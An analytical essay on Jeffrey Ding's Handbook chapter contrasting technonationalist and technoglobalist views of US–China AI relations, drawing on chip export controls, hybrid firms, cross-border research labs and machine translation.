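# Jeffrey Ding's "Dueling Perspectives" chapter: technonationalism and technoglobalism in US–China AI relations

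## The chapter and the origin of its two terms

"Dueling Perspectives in AI and U.S.-China Relations: Technonationalism vs. Technoglobalism" is a chapter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. It covers a disagreement about how to describe relations between the two leading countries in AI. Technonationalism is the view that technology is a national asset over which states compete, and that analysis should therefore focus on the nation-state. Technoglobalism is the view that technology develops through firms, people and knowledge that cross borders, which makes national accounts of it misleading. Ding says most analysis of AI and US–China relations is technonationalist, and he argues for taking technoglobalism seriously as well.

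The two views differ in their unit of analysis, the kind of actor whose gains, losses and choices a study counts. One researcher might total the AI papers, chips and engineers of each country and compare them. Another might follow a single company with investors in one country and laboratories in the other, and ask what that company gains. Both could use accurate figures, but the first researcher has assumed, before counting anything, that every paper and engineer belongs to one country or the other.

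Ding outlines the chapter in *Research*, a list of publications with their abstracts. The chapter begins with the growing competition between the United States and China in AI and the technonationalist habits of the people who write about it. It then offers a different framework by "decentering the nation-state as the key unit of analysis for technological change". Ding first discusses networks of firms and individuals that span the two countries and complicate any calculation of an American or a Chinese "national interest" in AI. Ding then turns to advances in AI itself, using the example of machine translation, which could bind the countries closer together. The stated aim of rebalancing the discussion is fairly modest, since a person can find national interests hard to calculate and still believe that they exist.

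### Dates and author

Ding listed the chapter as forthcoming in August 2021 and dates it to 2022, so he had very probably framed the argument before October 2022, when the US government imposed broad controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. Citations from the printed book give 2024 because Oxford University Press released the Handbook online first. Princeton University Library's catalogue describes the online edition by Bullock, Chen and colleagues (2022) as a work in development, with articles going online one at a time ahead of print. Another chapter, *Governing AI systems for public values* (2022), is dated 14 February 2022. The printed volume, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024), edited by Bullock, Chen and colleagues, came out in April 2024. Ding's chapter opens the section on international politics and is number 43 in the contents of the Indian edition by Bullock,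 Chen and colleagues (2025).

An early contents list, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Table of Contents*, lists Ding as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Ding also did the translations for ChinAI, a weekly newsletter. Ding explained on a McKinsey podcast that an issue usually carries a full English translation of a Chinese article, government white paper or blog post on AI, with a digest for readers who do not know the background. From 2019 to 2021 Ding was a consultant to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up to advise on the technology's consequences for American security. Much of Ding's own scholarship takes states as its unit of analysis. In the book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding examines why some states did better than others at spreading new technologies through their economies.

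### One laboratory, two descriptions

In 2017 Google opened an AI laboratory in Beijing to work with its laboratories in the United States, Canada and Europe. Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for machine learning at Google Cloud, argued that "the science of AI has no borders. Neither do its benefits." Evan Feigenbaum, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, uses the laboratory to illustrate how far innovation had spread across borders, and warns that governments were about to disrupt such arrangements (*In Asia, Disruptive Technonationalism Returns*, 2019). He describes technonationalists of any country as people who regard technology as fundamental to national security and economic competitiveness, and who want it widely diffused but closely held.

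A technonationalist would say that an American company is giving engineers in China experience at the frontier of a strategic technology. In October 2019, as Feigenbaum reports, Vice President Mike Pence warned that Beijing had "smashed the barriers between civilian and military technological domains". If Pence was right, what the engineers learn at Google may one day serve the Chinese military. This reasoning is based on relative gains, or what one side gains compared with its rival. A laboratory that leaves both countries better off still counts as a loss for the United States if China gains more from it. A technonationalist could also count the laboratory as a gain for the United States, because it employs Chinese talent at an American company. Two people could disagree about which judgment is correct while both assuming that gains and losses should be counted by country.

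A technoglobalist would look at the same facts about the laboratory but start with the company, Google, which hired researchers where it could find them and had them work with colleagues on two other continents. A technoglobalist would ask what Google gains over its competitors, how ideas travel between its offices, and where the researchers trained and will work next, and would not split the laboratory's output into American and Chinese shares, because several offices produced it together.

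### The rivalry with Japan

The terms "technonationalism" and "technoglobalism" predate American anxiety about China. They come from the 1980s and early 1990s, when the technological rival was Japan, a military ally of the United States, and the product in dispute was the semiconductor. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, American producers' share of the market among firms that made chips for sale to others fell from 60 percent in 1975 to under half ten years later, while the Japanese share doubled to 40 percent. The American industry's trade association accused the Japanese of unfair practices in 1983. In 1986, as Hart (1987) recounts in *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*, a major dispute broke out over the prices of Japanese chips in the United States and in third countries. The two governments signed a Semiconductor Trade Agreement that year,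 with Japanese promises to improve the position of American chipmakers.

A commercial loss alarmed the Pentagon because a military that depends on commercial chips has a stake in who makes them. Feigenbaum traces this dependence to a reversal in the 1960s. Until then, weapons programmes had produced the new technologies, such as radar, rockets and early computers, and civilian industry had benefited from the "spinoff". With microelectronics, commercial products began to drive innovation in weapons. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that leadership in electronic components was moving overseas. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, if the trend continued, American forces would depend on foreign suppliers for critical capabilities within a decade.

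The general mood was gloomy. Time's *Battle for The Future* cited an industry association's figures showing that electronics production rose 75 percent in Japan and 8 percent in the United States from 1984 through 1987. American chipmakers had by then formed a research consortium, Sematech, to develop advanced chipmaking tools. According to Time, the Defense Department's first contribution was $100 million, which brought Sematech's annual budget to $250 million. The government was paying private competitors to do research together because they were American. *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, a 2021 article by Ding and Allan Dafoe, applies one theory of what makes a technology "strategic" to both the rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s and current debates about AI.

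Early on, the terms "techno-nationalism" and "techno-globalism" (older texts tend to hyphenate both) were often used to criticize other people's views. Later writers usually credit the first term to Robert Reich, who taught at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government and wrote an essay on techno-nationalism in 1987. Reich used it to criticize the effort to keep American breakthroughs out of foreign, especially Japanese, hands. A few years later, Reich became Secretary of Labor. *The Perils Of Techno-Globalism*, a polemic from that time, charged that his writings had greatly strengthened techno-globalism. It grouped him with futurists such as George Gilder and the Tofflers, who expected rapid technological change to favour small, improvising enterprises over large institutions.

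An essay published in The American Prospect during George H. W. Bush's presidency described the same division under different names. One side feared that foreigners were exploiting American openness to take over industry after industry. The other side, mostly bankers, economists and senior officials, were "laissez-faire cosmopolitans" who wanted government to leave production to the market. The essay rejected both positions in favour of an "outward-looking economic nationalism".

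*Techno-nationalism and techno-globalism*, by the economists Ostry and Nelson (1995), is the first book-length treatment of the two terms. It covers the decline of American hegemony, the rise of technonationalism, the high-tech conflicts of the 1980s, and ways of coping with "system friction", the strain between differently organised national economies. The book argues that technology had come to spread faster, so competitors caught up sooner. High technology also required heavy investment, and to earn an adequate return, firms needed ready access to foreign markets, both to sell and to invest. Barriers abroad therefore mattered more. These included tariffs and investment rules, but also exclusive ties among a country's own producers, distributors and financiers, which official policy tolerated. The book warned of trade and subsidy wars.

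On this account, the two terms are less opposed than the word "dueling" suggests. If foreign markets are worth competing for because technology crosses borders easily, then the facts technoglobalists point to help produce the policies technonationalists recommend, and both can grow together.

### Edgerton's objections to both

David Edgerton, a historian of technology then at Imperial College London, makes the sharpest criticism of the vocabulary. In *Nations*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, Edgerton (2008) defines techno-nationalism much as Ding does, as the assumption that the nation is "the key unit of analysis for the study of technology". On this view, nations invent, fund research, and prosper according to how well they do both. He observes that Western analysts used the term mainly about Japan, and later about China, to describe something potentially dangerous. He finds the same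 attitude in nearly every country in the twentieth century, including Britain, France and the United States, with techno-nationalists in each claiming that their own country was unique.

Edgerton's main evidence against the assumption is that national spending on invention does not predict national growth. Italy overtook the United Kingdom in output per head in the 1980s while spending much less on research and development. The Soviet Union spent 2.9 percent of its national product on research in the late 1960s, the same proportion as the United States, and built the world's largest research workforce. Yet it has a reputation, which Edgerton says is perhaps unfair, for contributing almost nothing new to modern industry. Edgerton's explanation is that countries mostly use technology they did not invent. Germans invented the petrol-driven car, but by 1914 the United States dominated its production.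 The Wright brothers flew in America in 1903, but by 1914 Britain, France and Germany had much larger air fleets than the United States.

A standard argument for public research funding runs into the same difficulty. The argument is that individuals will pay for too little research because others can use the results without paying, so the government should step in. But foreigners can use the results too, so it is unclear why the Indian government should fund work that Pakistani or American citizens could exploit equally well. The reasoning holds only for a closed system. Edgerton allows that the United States came close to being one after the Second World War, when it dominated world research so heavily that its own inventions probably accounted for much of what it used. This exception is relevant here because American policy is half of Ding's subject.

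Edgerton also criticizes techno-globalism. Its adherents take the globe as their unit of analysis and have announced the end of the nation-state with each new technology, from the steamship and the aeroplane to radio, television and the internet. Henry Ford wrote in the 1920s that "the aeroplane and wireless know no boundary", and Fei-Fei Li said something similar about AI some ninety years later. Edgerton thinks techno-globalists have overlooked how much states continued to matter, and that both camps have neglected forces such as empire and the multinational firm that fit neither a national nor a global scheme.

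Writers have used the two terms for different kinds of things. Edgerton (2007), in *The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism*, says they "denote ideologies, rather than technological policies or realities". Others have used them for historical periods. According to the abstract of *Techno-Nationalism versus Techno-Globalism*, an article on Asian industrialisation, a techno-nationalistic "mode" prevailed until the 1960s, and a techno-globalistic one then spread through the newly industrialising economies and eventually to China. Ding's chapter uses them for perspectives, or ways of analysing. The distinction matters in practice because a government can adopt a thoroughly technonationalist policy towards an industry that a technoglobalist would describe more accurately.

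In the talk *Bringing techno-globalism back*, Ding had already conceded part of Edgerton's case against techno-globalism. The talk's summary dismisses the "end of geography" kind as an easy target and promises a "romantically realist" kind instead. Ding also traced discussion of an AI arms race and of decoupling, the deliberate reduction of ties between the American and Chinese technology sectors, to the assumption that the nation-state is the key unit. The chapter's abstract is consistent with the "romantically realist" kind. Edgerton's techno-globalists treat the whole world as the key unit, whereas Ding focuses on firms and individuals, and governments can act on these through their headquarters and passports.

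## The technonationalist case

Officials and government advisers have made the fullest case for technonationalism, usually while recommending a policy. They argue that AI adds to a country's military and economic power, so a country has reason to worry when a rival gains more from AI than it does. Some inputs to AI come from so few suppliers that a government can deny them to a rival. They conclude that governments should intervene because companies have little reason to weigh national security when they decide what to sell or where to do research.

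### Power and relative gains

The most detailed American version of the technonationalist case is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), which Ding advised. In its chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the commissioners argue that the country with the most resilient and productive economy will be best placed to lead the world, and they describe AI as a new pillar of strategic competition. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work fear that AI tools "will be weapons of first resort in future conflicts". Trump administration officials start from the same premise in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), and expect whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits".

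Economic power alone would not make a rival's progress alarming, since two countries can grow richer together. NSCAI's commissioners concede this. They list China's respected research papers, its start-ups and its companies' laboratories in the United States, but write that "none of this would concern us" on security grounds if China did not have a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests. The concern with relative gains therefore depends on a judgment about the Chinese government. But technonationalists have not always judged rivals by their governments, since Americans worried about Japan's chips when Japan was a democracy and an ally.

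Progress in civilian AI matters for security only if the military can use it. Like Pence in 2019, Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that civilian breakthroughs in China flow directly to its security institutions. Ding disagrees in a working paper, *The Best of Both Worlds?*, which measures how much a country's defence and commercial industries share research, technology, infrastructure and investment. By this measure, China lags well behind the United States. If Ding is right, American officials overestimate what the Chinese military gains from advances in civilian AI, though it presumably gains something.

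Technonationalists also differ over how large a lead is enough. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) set a goal of staying two generations ahead of China in the most advanced chips. Eighteen months later, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected this "sliding scale" and said that in advanced logic and memory chips the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible". The older rule allowed American companies to sell China an old generation of chips once a newer one existed, because the gap stayed the same, but under Sullivan's rule any Chinese advance in these chips is a loss, however large the US lead. Sullivan limited the rule to a few foundational technologies. He gave the speech the month before the broad chip controls of October 2022.

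### Chokepoints

NSCAI thought that controls on hardware could hold China back, but that controls on AI algorithms would probably fail because algorithms are widely available. It saw the equipment that makes advanced chips as the best target, particularly photolithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. China accounted for 29 percent of world imports of chipmaking equipment from 2014 to 2018, and none of the largest or most sophisticated manufacturers were based there. The commissioners wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse, as a rule, to license sales of the most advanced lithography machines to China. They expected this to make it hard for China to build cutting-edge chip factories and to complicate repairs at its older ones.

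NSCAI's *Technology Protection* says that governments should use export controls to slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies, as well as to keep weapons from enemies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later made the underlying claim about dependence in general terms, saying that China cannot make advanced chips without the talent, know-how and technology of "a small group of democratic countries".

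The United States is also vulnerable to chokepoints. Schmidt and Work noted that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. A recent shortage had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion, and they thought a deliberate blockage would cost far more. They recommended spending perhaps $35 billion to revive American chipmaking. That same year, Sullivan (2021) warned in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* of competitors that dominate critical supply chains and use that dominance "coercively".

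Chinese planners have drawn a similar conclusion from their own dependence on foreign suppliers. Their policy, called indigenous innovation, is to develop key technologies at home. In an interview with Falci (2022), *Jeffrey Ding on the Current State of US-China Technological Decoupling*, Ding identifies this policy in China's 2006 plan for science and technology and in Made in China 2025, which the State Council issued in 2015. The 2015 plan sets a benchmark for local producers to supply 70 percent of components in some key industries. Under such a target, whether a component counts as secure depends on its maker's nationality. American officials saw the plan as a threat, and the US Trade Representative's March 2018 report on Chinese trade practices mentions it 116 times.

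Ding told Falci that China often misses its self-sufficiency targets and is mistaken to think it can make every critical component itself. He thinks China would be safer buying from many countries, so that no single country could cut it off. A Chinese technonationalist could accept this advice, since the goal is still China's security. But the advice only works for goods with many suppliers, which excludes advanced lithography machines.

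### What companies leave out

The U.S. House of Representatives (2023) found in a committee report that American investors "wittingly and unwittingly" support China's defence industry. Whether or not the investors know, they keep the profits while the country as a whole bears any cost to its security. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, the 2021 article by Ding and Dafoe, makes externalities the test of whether a government should treat something as strategic:

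Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic usefulness. The externality is the part of its costs or benefits that companies and individual military services ignore. Nationalization here means the extent to which the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important to an army, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so they need no attention from the top of government. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because, as Edgerton argued, foreigners can use the results too.

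Ding and Dafoe distinguish three kinds of externality, and AI involves all of them:

- **Cumulative.** Early success makes later success easier and keeps newcomers out, so companies may invest too little to break in without help from the state. Large platforms such as Facebook and Amazon seem to benefit from a cycle in which users supply data, the data improve the AI models, and better models attract more users. The military effect varies. An army will struggle to keep a lead in image recognition, which builds on open civilian research, but may keep one in complex weapons that are hard to combine with AI.
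- **Infrastructure.** The benefits spread across a whole economy or military, and the inventor cannot charge for most of them. AI as a whole is the example here, because like electricity it could improve many industries over several decades. Private investors will capture only part of the gain and so will probably invest too little.
- **Dependency.** Supply comes from a few sources and there are few substitutes. A company that buys AI chips from one foreign supplier considers the price and the risk to its own business, but does not bear the full cost to the country if the supply stops.

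Technonationalists need to show that markets neglect national security, and the theory gives them a good argument. The theory is less helpful to those concerned mainly with denying technology to China. Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important of the three for AI, and that problem is remedied by public investment and wider use. They think dependency has received a disproportionate share of attention.

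The theory can also support opposite policies for the same product. American companies had about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment, so restricting sales to China would exploit China's dependency. But the industry also has cumulative advantages, which are a reason to earn as much revenue as possible worldwide, and Ding and Dafoe warn that European and Japanese sellers could benefit from the sales Americans lost.

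Governments may also misjudge which assets are strategic. During the rivalry with Japan, American analysts counted a high-technology trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985 to 1988. Others counted by product instead of by industry, which excluded scales and cash registers, and found a surplus of $3.5 billion. In 1986 the government negotiated limits on imports of machine tools from Japan and other countries. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who had begun to reduce American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe conclude that identifying a strategic asset is only a starting point, since government failure could do more harm than the market failure it was supposed to correct.

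### How far governments should go

NSCAI wanted the White House to run technology strategy through a new council under the vice president, but it rejected a state-directed economy. It also opposed a general break with China and recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors. In its blueprint, the commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could leave American chipmakers worse off overall. It also wanted to keep most research ties. According to NSCAI, 85 to 90 percent of the top Chinese PhD-level talent at American universities stayed in the United States after graduating. Someone who counts gains by country can therefore favour admitting Chinese students, and technonationalism does not require decoupling in every field.

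Later officials were more ambitious. Sullivan praised the CHIPS Act's $52 billion for American semiconductors and described export controls as a way to "impose costs on adversaries", as they had on Russia, which was using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. In 2025 the White House proposed to deny advanced computing to adversaries while selling American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American "AI alliance". It also encouraged American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, arguing that they could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". Here technonationalists want to give a technology away, even to rivals, because they expect their own country to gain from its spread.

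### The laboratory in numbers

Speaking to Falci on 4 October 2022, Ding summed up the objection to laboratories like Google's in Beijing as "it might help China more". He countered that if Americans left the Chinese innovation network altogether, European firms would "just step right in".

To test this reply with an invented example, suppose an American company's laboratory in Beijing adds 10 units of technological capability to the United States and 15 to China. If the company closes the laboratory, the United States loses 10 units but gains 5 relative to China. Now suppose a European firm opens a replacement that adds *r* units to China.

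| Invented case | US gain | China's gain | US minus China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory stays open | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Closed, no replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Closed, *r* = 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Closed, *r* = 5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Closed, *r* = 12 | 0 | 12 | −12 |

Closing the laboratory improves the American position only if *r* is below 5. If the European firm replaces just a third of what the Americans provided, the benefit disappears, and the United States has still lost its 10 units. This makes Ding's reply stronger than it may sound, though Ding gives no estimate of *r*. For a laboratory, *r* could easily be high, because the researchers already live in Beijing, and if a Chinese company hires them, that also counts towards *r*.

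The result also depends on how much China's gains harm the United States. If each unit China gains does as much harm as the United States losing *k* units of its own, closing the laboratory is worthwhile when *k* × (15 − *r*) is more than 10. The table uses a *k* of 1. Someone who expects China to use the technology in a war might set *k* at 2 and favour closing as long as *r* was below 10. If *k* is one half, closing is never worthwhile, even with no replacement at all. Officials who agree about the laboratory and about European firms can therefore disagree about what to do because they disagree about how dangerous China is.

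Technonationalists can also try to reduce *r*. NSCAI wanted Dutch and Japanese cooperation because it recognised that controls on globally available products are only as strong as "their weakest link". The White House says allies should "not backfill", meaning they should not supply what American companies no longer can. It threatens those that do with secondary tariffs and with the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods that foreign companies make with American technology. For lithography machines this might bring *r* close to zero, since only a few companies could replace the supply. Ding's reply therefore works poorly for chokepoints, but it works well for laboratories and universities, because it is much harder to see how any government could stop every European and Chinese employer from hiring engineers in Beijing.

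Ding also objected to treating the contest as "a two-player game", and the table has no column for Europe. The White House wants the United States "and its allies" to win the race, so it might count European gains on the American side. If the new laboratory adds 10 units to Europe and 15 to China, the alliance's position is the same as before, except that 10 units have moved from the United States to Europe.

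## Ding's case for technoglobalism

The calculation about the Beijing laboratory assigned each country a number of units, but Ding doubts that anyone can reliably work out which country gains what from AI. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) cites the chapter for the point that states depend on globalized data, computing resources and talent, which makes zero-sum competition difficult. In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding contrasted AI with nuclear missiles. Americans could count missiles during the Cold War and worry about a "missile gap", but a military that adopts AI changes its logistics, communications and information systems all at once, so there is no single thing to count.

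### Companies of uncertain nationality

A company's profits and know-how add to a national total only if the company belongs to a nation. In *Measuring China's Technological Self-Reliance Drive*, Ding (2023) finds that a company's nationality is often unclear, even in the industries that matter most to Chinese planners. He borrows the idea of the hybrid firm from Douglas Fuller, who studied the most successful firms in China's information-technology industries. A hybrid firm has owners, staff, funding or operations that span countries, so people can dispute its nationality. Fuller's hybrids have their headquarters and main business in China but rely heavily on foreign investors and foreign leaders, who are often ethnic Chinese with citizenship abroad. Fuller thinks these firms do well because they fit into Chinese industry while their offshore investors impose financial discipline.

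China's leading chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), is one of these hybrid firms. An American citizen founded it, Taiwanese engineers have mostly led it, and Silicon Valley venture capital supported it. Chinese officials needed such companies to meet the usual benchmark for independence in semiconductors, which was for China to make 70 percent of the chips it uses by 2025. But they did not fully trust the people in charge. Chiang Shang-yi, a veteran of the Taiwanese chip industry who joined SMIC's board in 2016, believed the government was wary of him because "this guy's not only Taiwanese, he's also [a] U.S. citizen". Partly because of this distrust, Chinese state funds have backed efforts to take hybrid firms off foreign stock exchanges.

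The benchmark has a similar problem because it includes chips that Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC make in China, and Ding notes that these companies are not firmly committed to China's technonationalist ambitions. China could therefore reach 70 percent and still depend on decisions made in Seoul and Taipei. Even with these chips included, the research firm IC Insights predicted that China would make only 21 percent of the chips it consumes by 2026. The United States would also miss the benchmark, though Ding calls it the undisputed leader in the industry. In 2019 it had 11 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity and accounted for 25 percent of chip consumption.

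Chinese internet companies became hybrids more deliberately. China restricts foreign investment in the sector, so a company registers a shell in an offshore financial centre such as the Cayman Islands. Foreigners invest in the shell, which controls the Chinese business through contracts. Sina, which owns the social network Weibo, did this first, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the AI company SenseTime followed. In 2015 Alibaba's chairman, Jack Ma, said he was confused because mainland China considered the company foreign-invested, the US commerce secretary called it Chinese, and Taiwan had just classified it as mainland-funded.

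Ding's working paper *Who is Us* develops a theory from such cases. The title comes from Robert Reich, who argued in 1990 that a foreign-owned company doing most of its research and hiring in the United States was more American than a US-owned company doing most of both abroad. The economist Laura Tyson replied that American ownership still mattered. Ding compares how policymakers in China, India and Japan decided which companies counted towards "independent" innovation. He theorizes that today's rising powers decide this more flexibly than their predecessors did, because they rely more on foreign investment and on technical communities that cross borders.

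Local officials have an interest in keeping the line between Chinese and foreign companies flexible. If Beijing judges a city by its patents and high-tech exports, a foreign-owned factory helps as much as a Chinese one. China set up high-tech zones to upgrade domestic technology, but by 2009 foreign-invested companies produced more than half of the zones' exports. A local government may count as success what the central government would call dependence, which makes it even harder to say what "China" gains from a given company.

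A technonationalist can reply that governments decide a company's nationality whenever they need to. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial-recognition company, gets much of its money from state funds, and Chinese observers describe it as purely domestically funded. Officials invited it to help write facial-recognition standards in three forums, as they did with hardly any other AI company, and industry observers thought its background might help it win projects involving national security. In spring 2026, China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had started in China (Zhang 2026). Nationality may be even easier to decide for military purposes. SMIC's main operations are in China, where the government can give it orders whatever its founder's citizenship, so an American official worried about war does not need to know who receives its profits.

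Ding's argument survives this for economic policy but, I would not say, for war.

A government that can give a company orders must still work out whether the company's foreign ties help or harm the country, and cutting those ties has drawbacks. Ding says China cannot reach its chip target without more output from foreign-owned firms. AI companies that depend on government security contracts may also struggle to find wider uses for their technology, which is why Chinese computer-vision companies have been moving into finance and retail. In a war, the government's power to give orders would matter more than these concerns.

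### Researchers who work across borders

Ding (2019), in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI*, argues that a techno-nationalist approach to Chinese AI "will miss much of the story", and uses Microsoft Research Asia as an example. Microsoft opened the laboratory in Beijing in 1998, nearly twenty years before Google opened one there. It was Microsoft's largest research centre outside its headquarters. It first attracted talent from overseas and then trained people in China, including more than 4,800 Chinese interns. Microsoft also benefited. Zhou Ming, who had taught for eight years at Tsinghua University in Beijing, became one of the laboratory's first researchers, and twenty years later he was still making what Ding calls immense contributions to the company.

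Patents show the same pattern on a larger scale. *The Globalization of R&D* found that multinationals from advanced economies were responsible for much of the rapid growth in US patents from China and India. The work behind these patents also depended heavily on collaboration between local inventors and inventors in advanced economies. Counting patents by country would credit China with all the Chinese patents and might exaggerate the challenge to the United States. But this evidence is older, and Chinese companies have since become much stronger. Summers and Kwok (2018), in *Arguments Over Innovation Capacity*, argue more generally that networks linking companies and researchers across borders produce innovation, and that the United States and China are not two separate economies. They accept that national borders will still matter.

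A technonationalist could object that Microsoft trained its own competitors, and could cite Ding's own account as evidence of an American loss. More than 500 of the former interns were working at large Chinese technology companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, and Ding writes that the seeds of China's AI development are in the laboratory.

The laboratory's work also raised a military objection. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that its researchers had written three papers the previous year with colleagues at China's military-run National University of Defense Technology, and that the work could be useful for surveillance and censorship. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* reviewed Ding's observations about Chinese AI that same day and said that only the one about collaboration with Americans might soon be out of date. But according to *In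 Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), American and Chinese researchers still collaborate more than those of any other two countries.

A technoglobalist can answer that the intern figures show where some of the trainees went but not what they would have learned elsewhere, and that there is no comparable figure for what Microsoft gained from two decades of Chinese research. The 500 are also only about a tenth of the total, and some of the others may have gone abroad or stayed with Microsoft.

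The argument that the research was open anyway is less convincing. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 article on how countries share nuclear safety technology, Ding argues that sharing complex technologies requires scientists to pass on tacit knowledge, which people learn by working together and cannot easily write down. If this also applies to AI, an intern at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory learned things that a reader of its papers did not. That would make the laboratory a stronger example of technology crossing borders, but it would also give technonationalists more reason to worry.

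Researchers are also connected through their tools. A 2021 report on Chinese talent in computer vision, the branch of AI that analyses images, included a survey with 1,578 responses from students and researchers. Over 70 percent of those employed in the field used PyTorch, a free software framework from Facebook, while 6.5 percent had used a Chinese framework. Among students, fewer than 2 percent had used a Chinese one. A technoglobalist would see a shared research community in these figures. Chinese officials, who see dependence on a foreign supplier, have promoted domestic alternatives with limited success.

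### Machine translation

Ding's remaining argument is about the effects of using AI, specifically for machine translation. Language differences add a cost to every contract, product listing and research article that crosses a border. A large company can pay translators for an important deal, but for a small sale or a minor article, translation may cost more than it is worth, so the sale never happens and nobody reads the article. Machine translation cuts this cost to almost nothing, so more goods and ideas should cross the border, and more people on each side should have something to lose if governments cut off that exchange.

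The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that machine translation increased international trade on eBay, which supports the claim that cheaper translation leads to more trade. The result may not carry over to the trade that worries governments. Better translation helps eBay buyers understand listings, but it will not get a Chinese company the American export licence it needs to buy advanced chips.

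Machine translation should help Americans more than Chinese readers, because Americans have more left to read. Ding wrote in 2019 that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western AI news within a day or two, while much less went the other way. Most Chinese researchers can also read English. On the McKinsey Global Institute podcast in 2021, he said that the gap was closing a little, but that translation into English was nowhere near the scale of translation into Chinese. By the time of his interview with Wiblin and Harris, machine translation had become good enough that he expected people with no Chinese to be able to work from Chinese sources. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research organisation he worked with, was trying to build an automated system for translating them in bulk.

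Technonationalists also have a reason to like machine translation. If Chinese researchers already know what American laboratories publish, a technology that lets Americans read Chinese work narrows a Chinese advantage, without any agreement between the two governments or improvement in their relations.

Whether better reading makes people less hostile depends on what they find. Ding thinks Western observers consistently overestimate Chinese AI, and some Chinese articles would reassure them. One by the investor Li Guofei, based on interviews with Tencent insiders, reported that the company's algorithms still profiled users imprecisely because departments kept customer data to themselves, and that "pitifully few" engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. But in the same 2019 article, Ding reported that the facial-recognition company Megvii had become an official technical supporter of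 a public security video laboratory in Xinjiang, where the government was carrying out mass surveillance. An American who read both would probably worry less about competition from Chinese AI companies but object to them more.

The broader record does not show that contact leads to good relations. Chinese researchers have read English for decades, yet Chinese planners still pursued indigenous innovation. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration while cooperation on policy broke down. Ding's research on nuclear safety suggests a more limited benefit, that contact between scientists makes particular kinds of help possible. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety even in the fiercest periods of the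 Cold War, while remaining enemies. Washington still withheld complex safety technology from China in the 1990s.

The word "bind" in the chapter's abstract is perhaps better understood as dependence than as friendship. Trade and shared research make cutting ties more damaging, whatever the two governments think of each other. They also create the chokepoints that technonationalists want to use or escape.

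AI can also push the two countries apart, as Ding acknowledged in his introduction to the geopolitics chapter of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021). He wrote that improved translation was strengthening economic interdependence, while the Chinese government's use of facial recognition for surveillance was fracturing supply chains between the two countries. Finding the net effect would require adding up all the applications of AI, which were still changing. Ding thus offers machine translation as an example of what AI could do to relations between the countries, not as a forecast.

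### Where Ding comes down

Ding wants technoglobalism to rebalance the discussion, so his case still leaves room for states and rivalry. The label "romantically realist," from his 2020 talk, presumably means accepting that governments compete and can disrupt cross-border ties, while still thinking those ties are worth keeping.

In practice, this position can come close to moderate technonationalism. NSCAI's commissioners also wanted to keep most research ties, but they judged those ties by what the United States gained and might change their minds if Chinese graduates started going home. Ding objects to judging ties by national gain. His objection would still apply if the United States began to lose from them, though a government that had to decide on visas would then want another standard to use.

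Ding's own later work often compares countries. *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* examines Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution, how the United States and Germany overtook Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the third. The book compares states throughout and explains their success by national institutions, such as education systems that teach engineering skills widely. On the McKinsey podcast, Ding said the spread of computers across American manufacturing and services was a key reason Japan never completely overtook the United States in productivity.

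So the book does return to the nation as its unit of analysis, but it gives less weight to where an invention comes from. A country can gain more from a foreign invention than the inventor's own country does if it adopts the invention more widely. This is close to Edgerton's point about cars and aeroplanes, and the argument depends on the technoglobalist assumption that technology crosses borders fairly easily. That assumption is weakest for advanced chips, since a country cannot spread a technology through its economy if a rival refuses to sell it.

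Ding's other work also focuses on firms and cross-border networks. In *Reputation Collectives* (2026), Ding and Dennis Li ask how China achieved a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power when many analysts expected accidents. They argue that in such industries an accident at one company damages the reputation of every company, so international industry associations press the laggards to improve and help pay for the improvements. In this case a network of companies changes behaviour inside China, which is largely what one would expect from the chapter.

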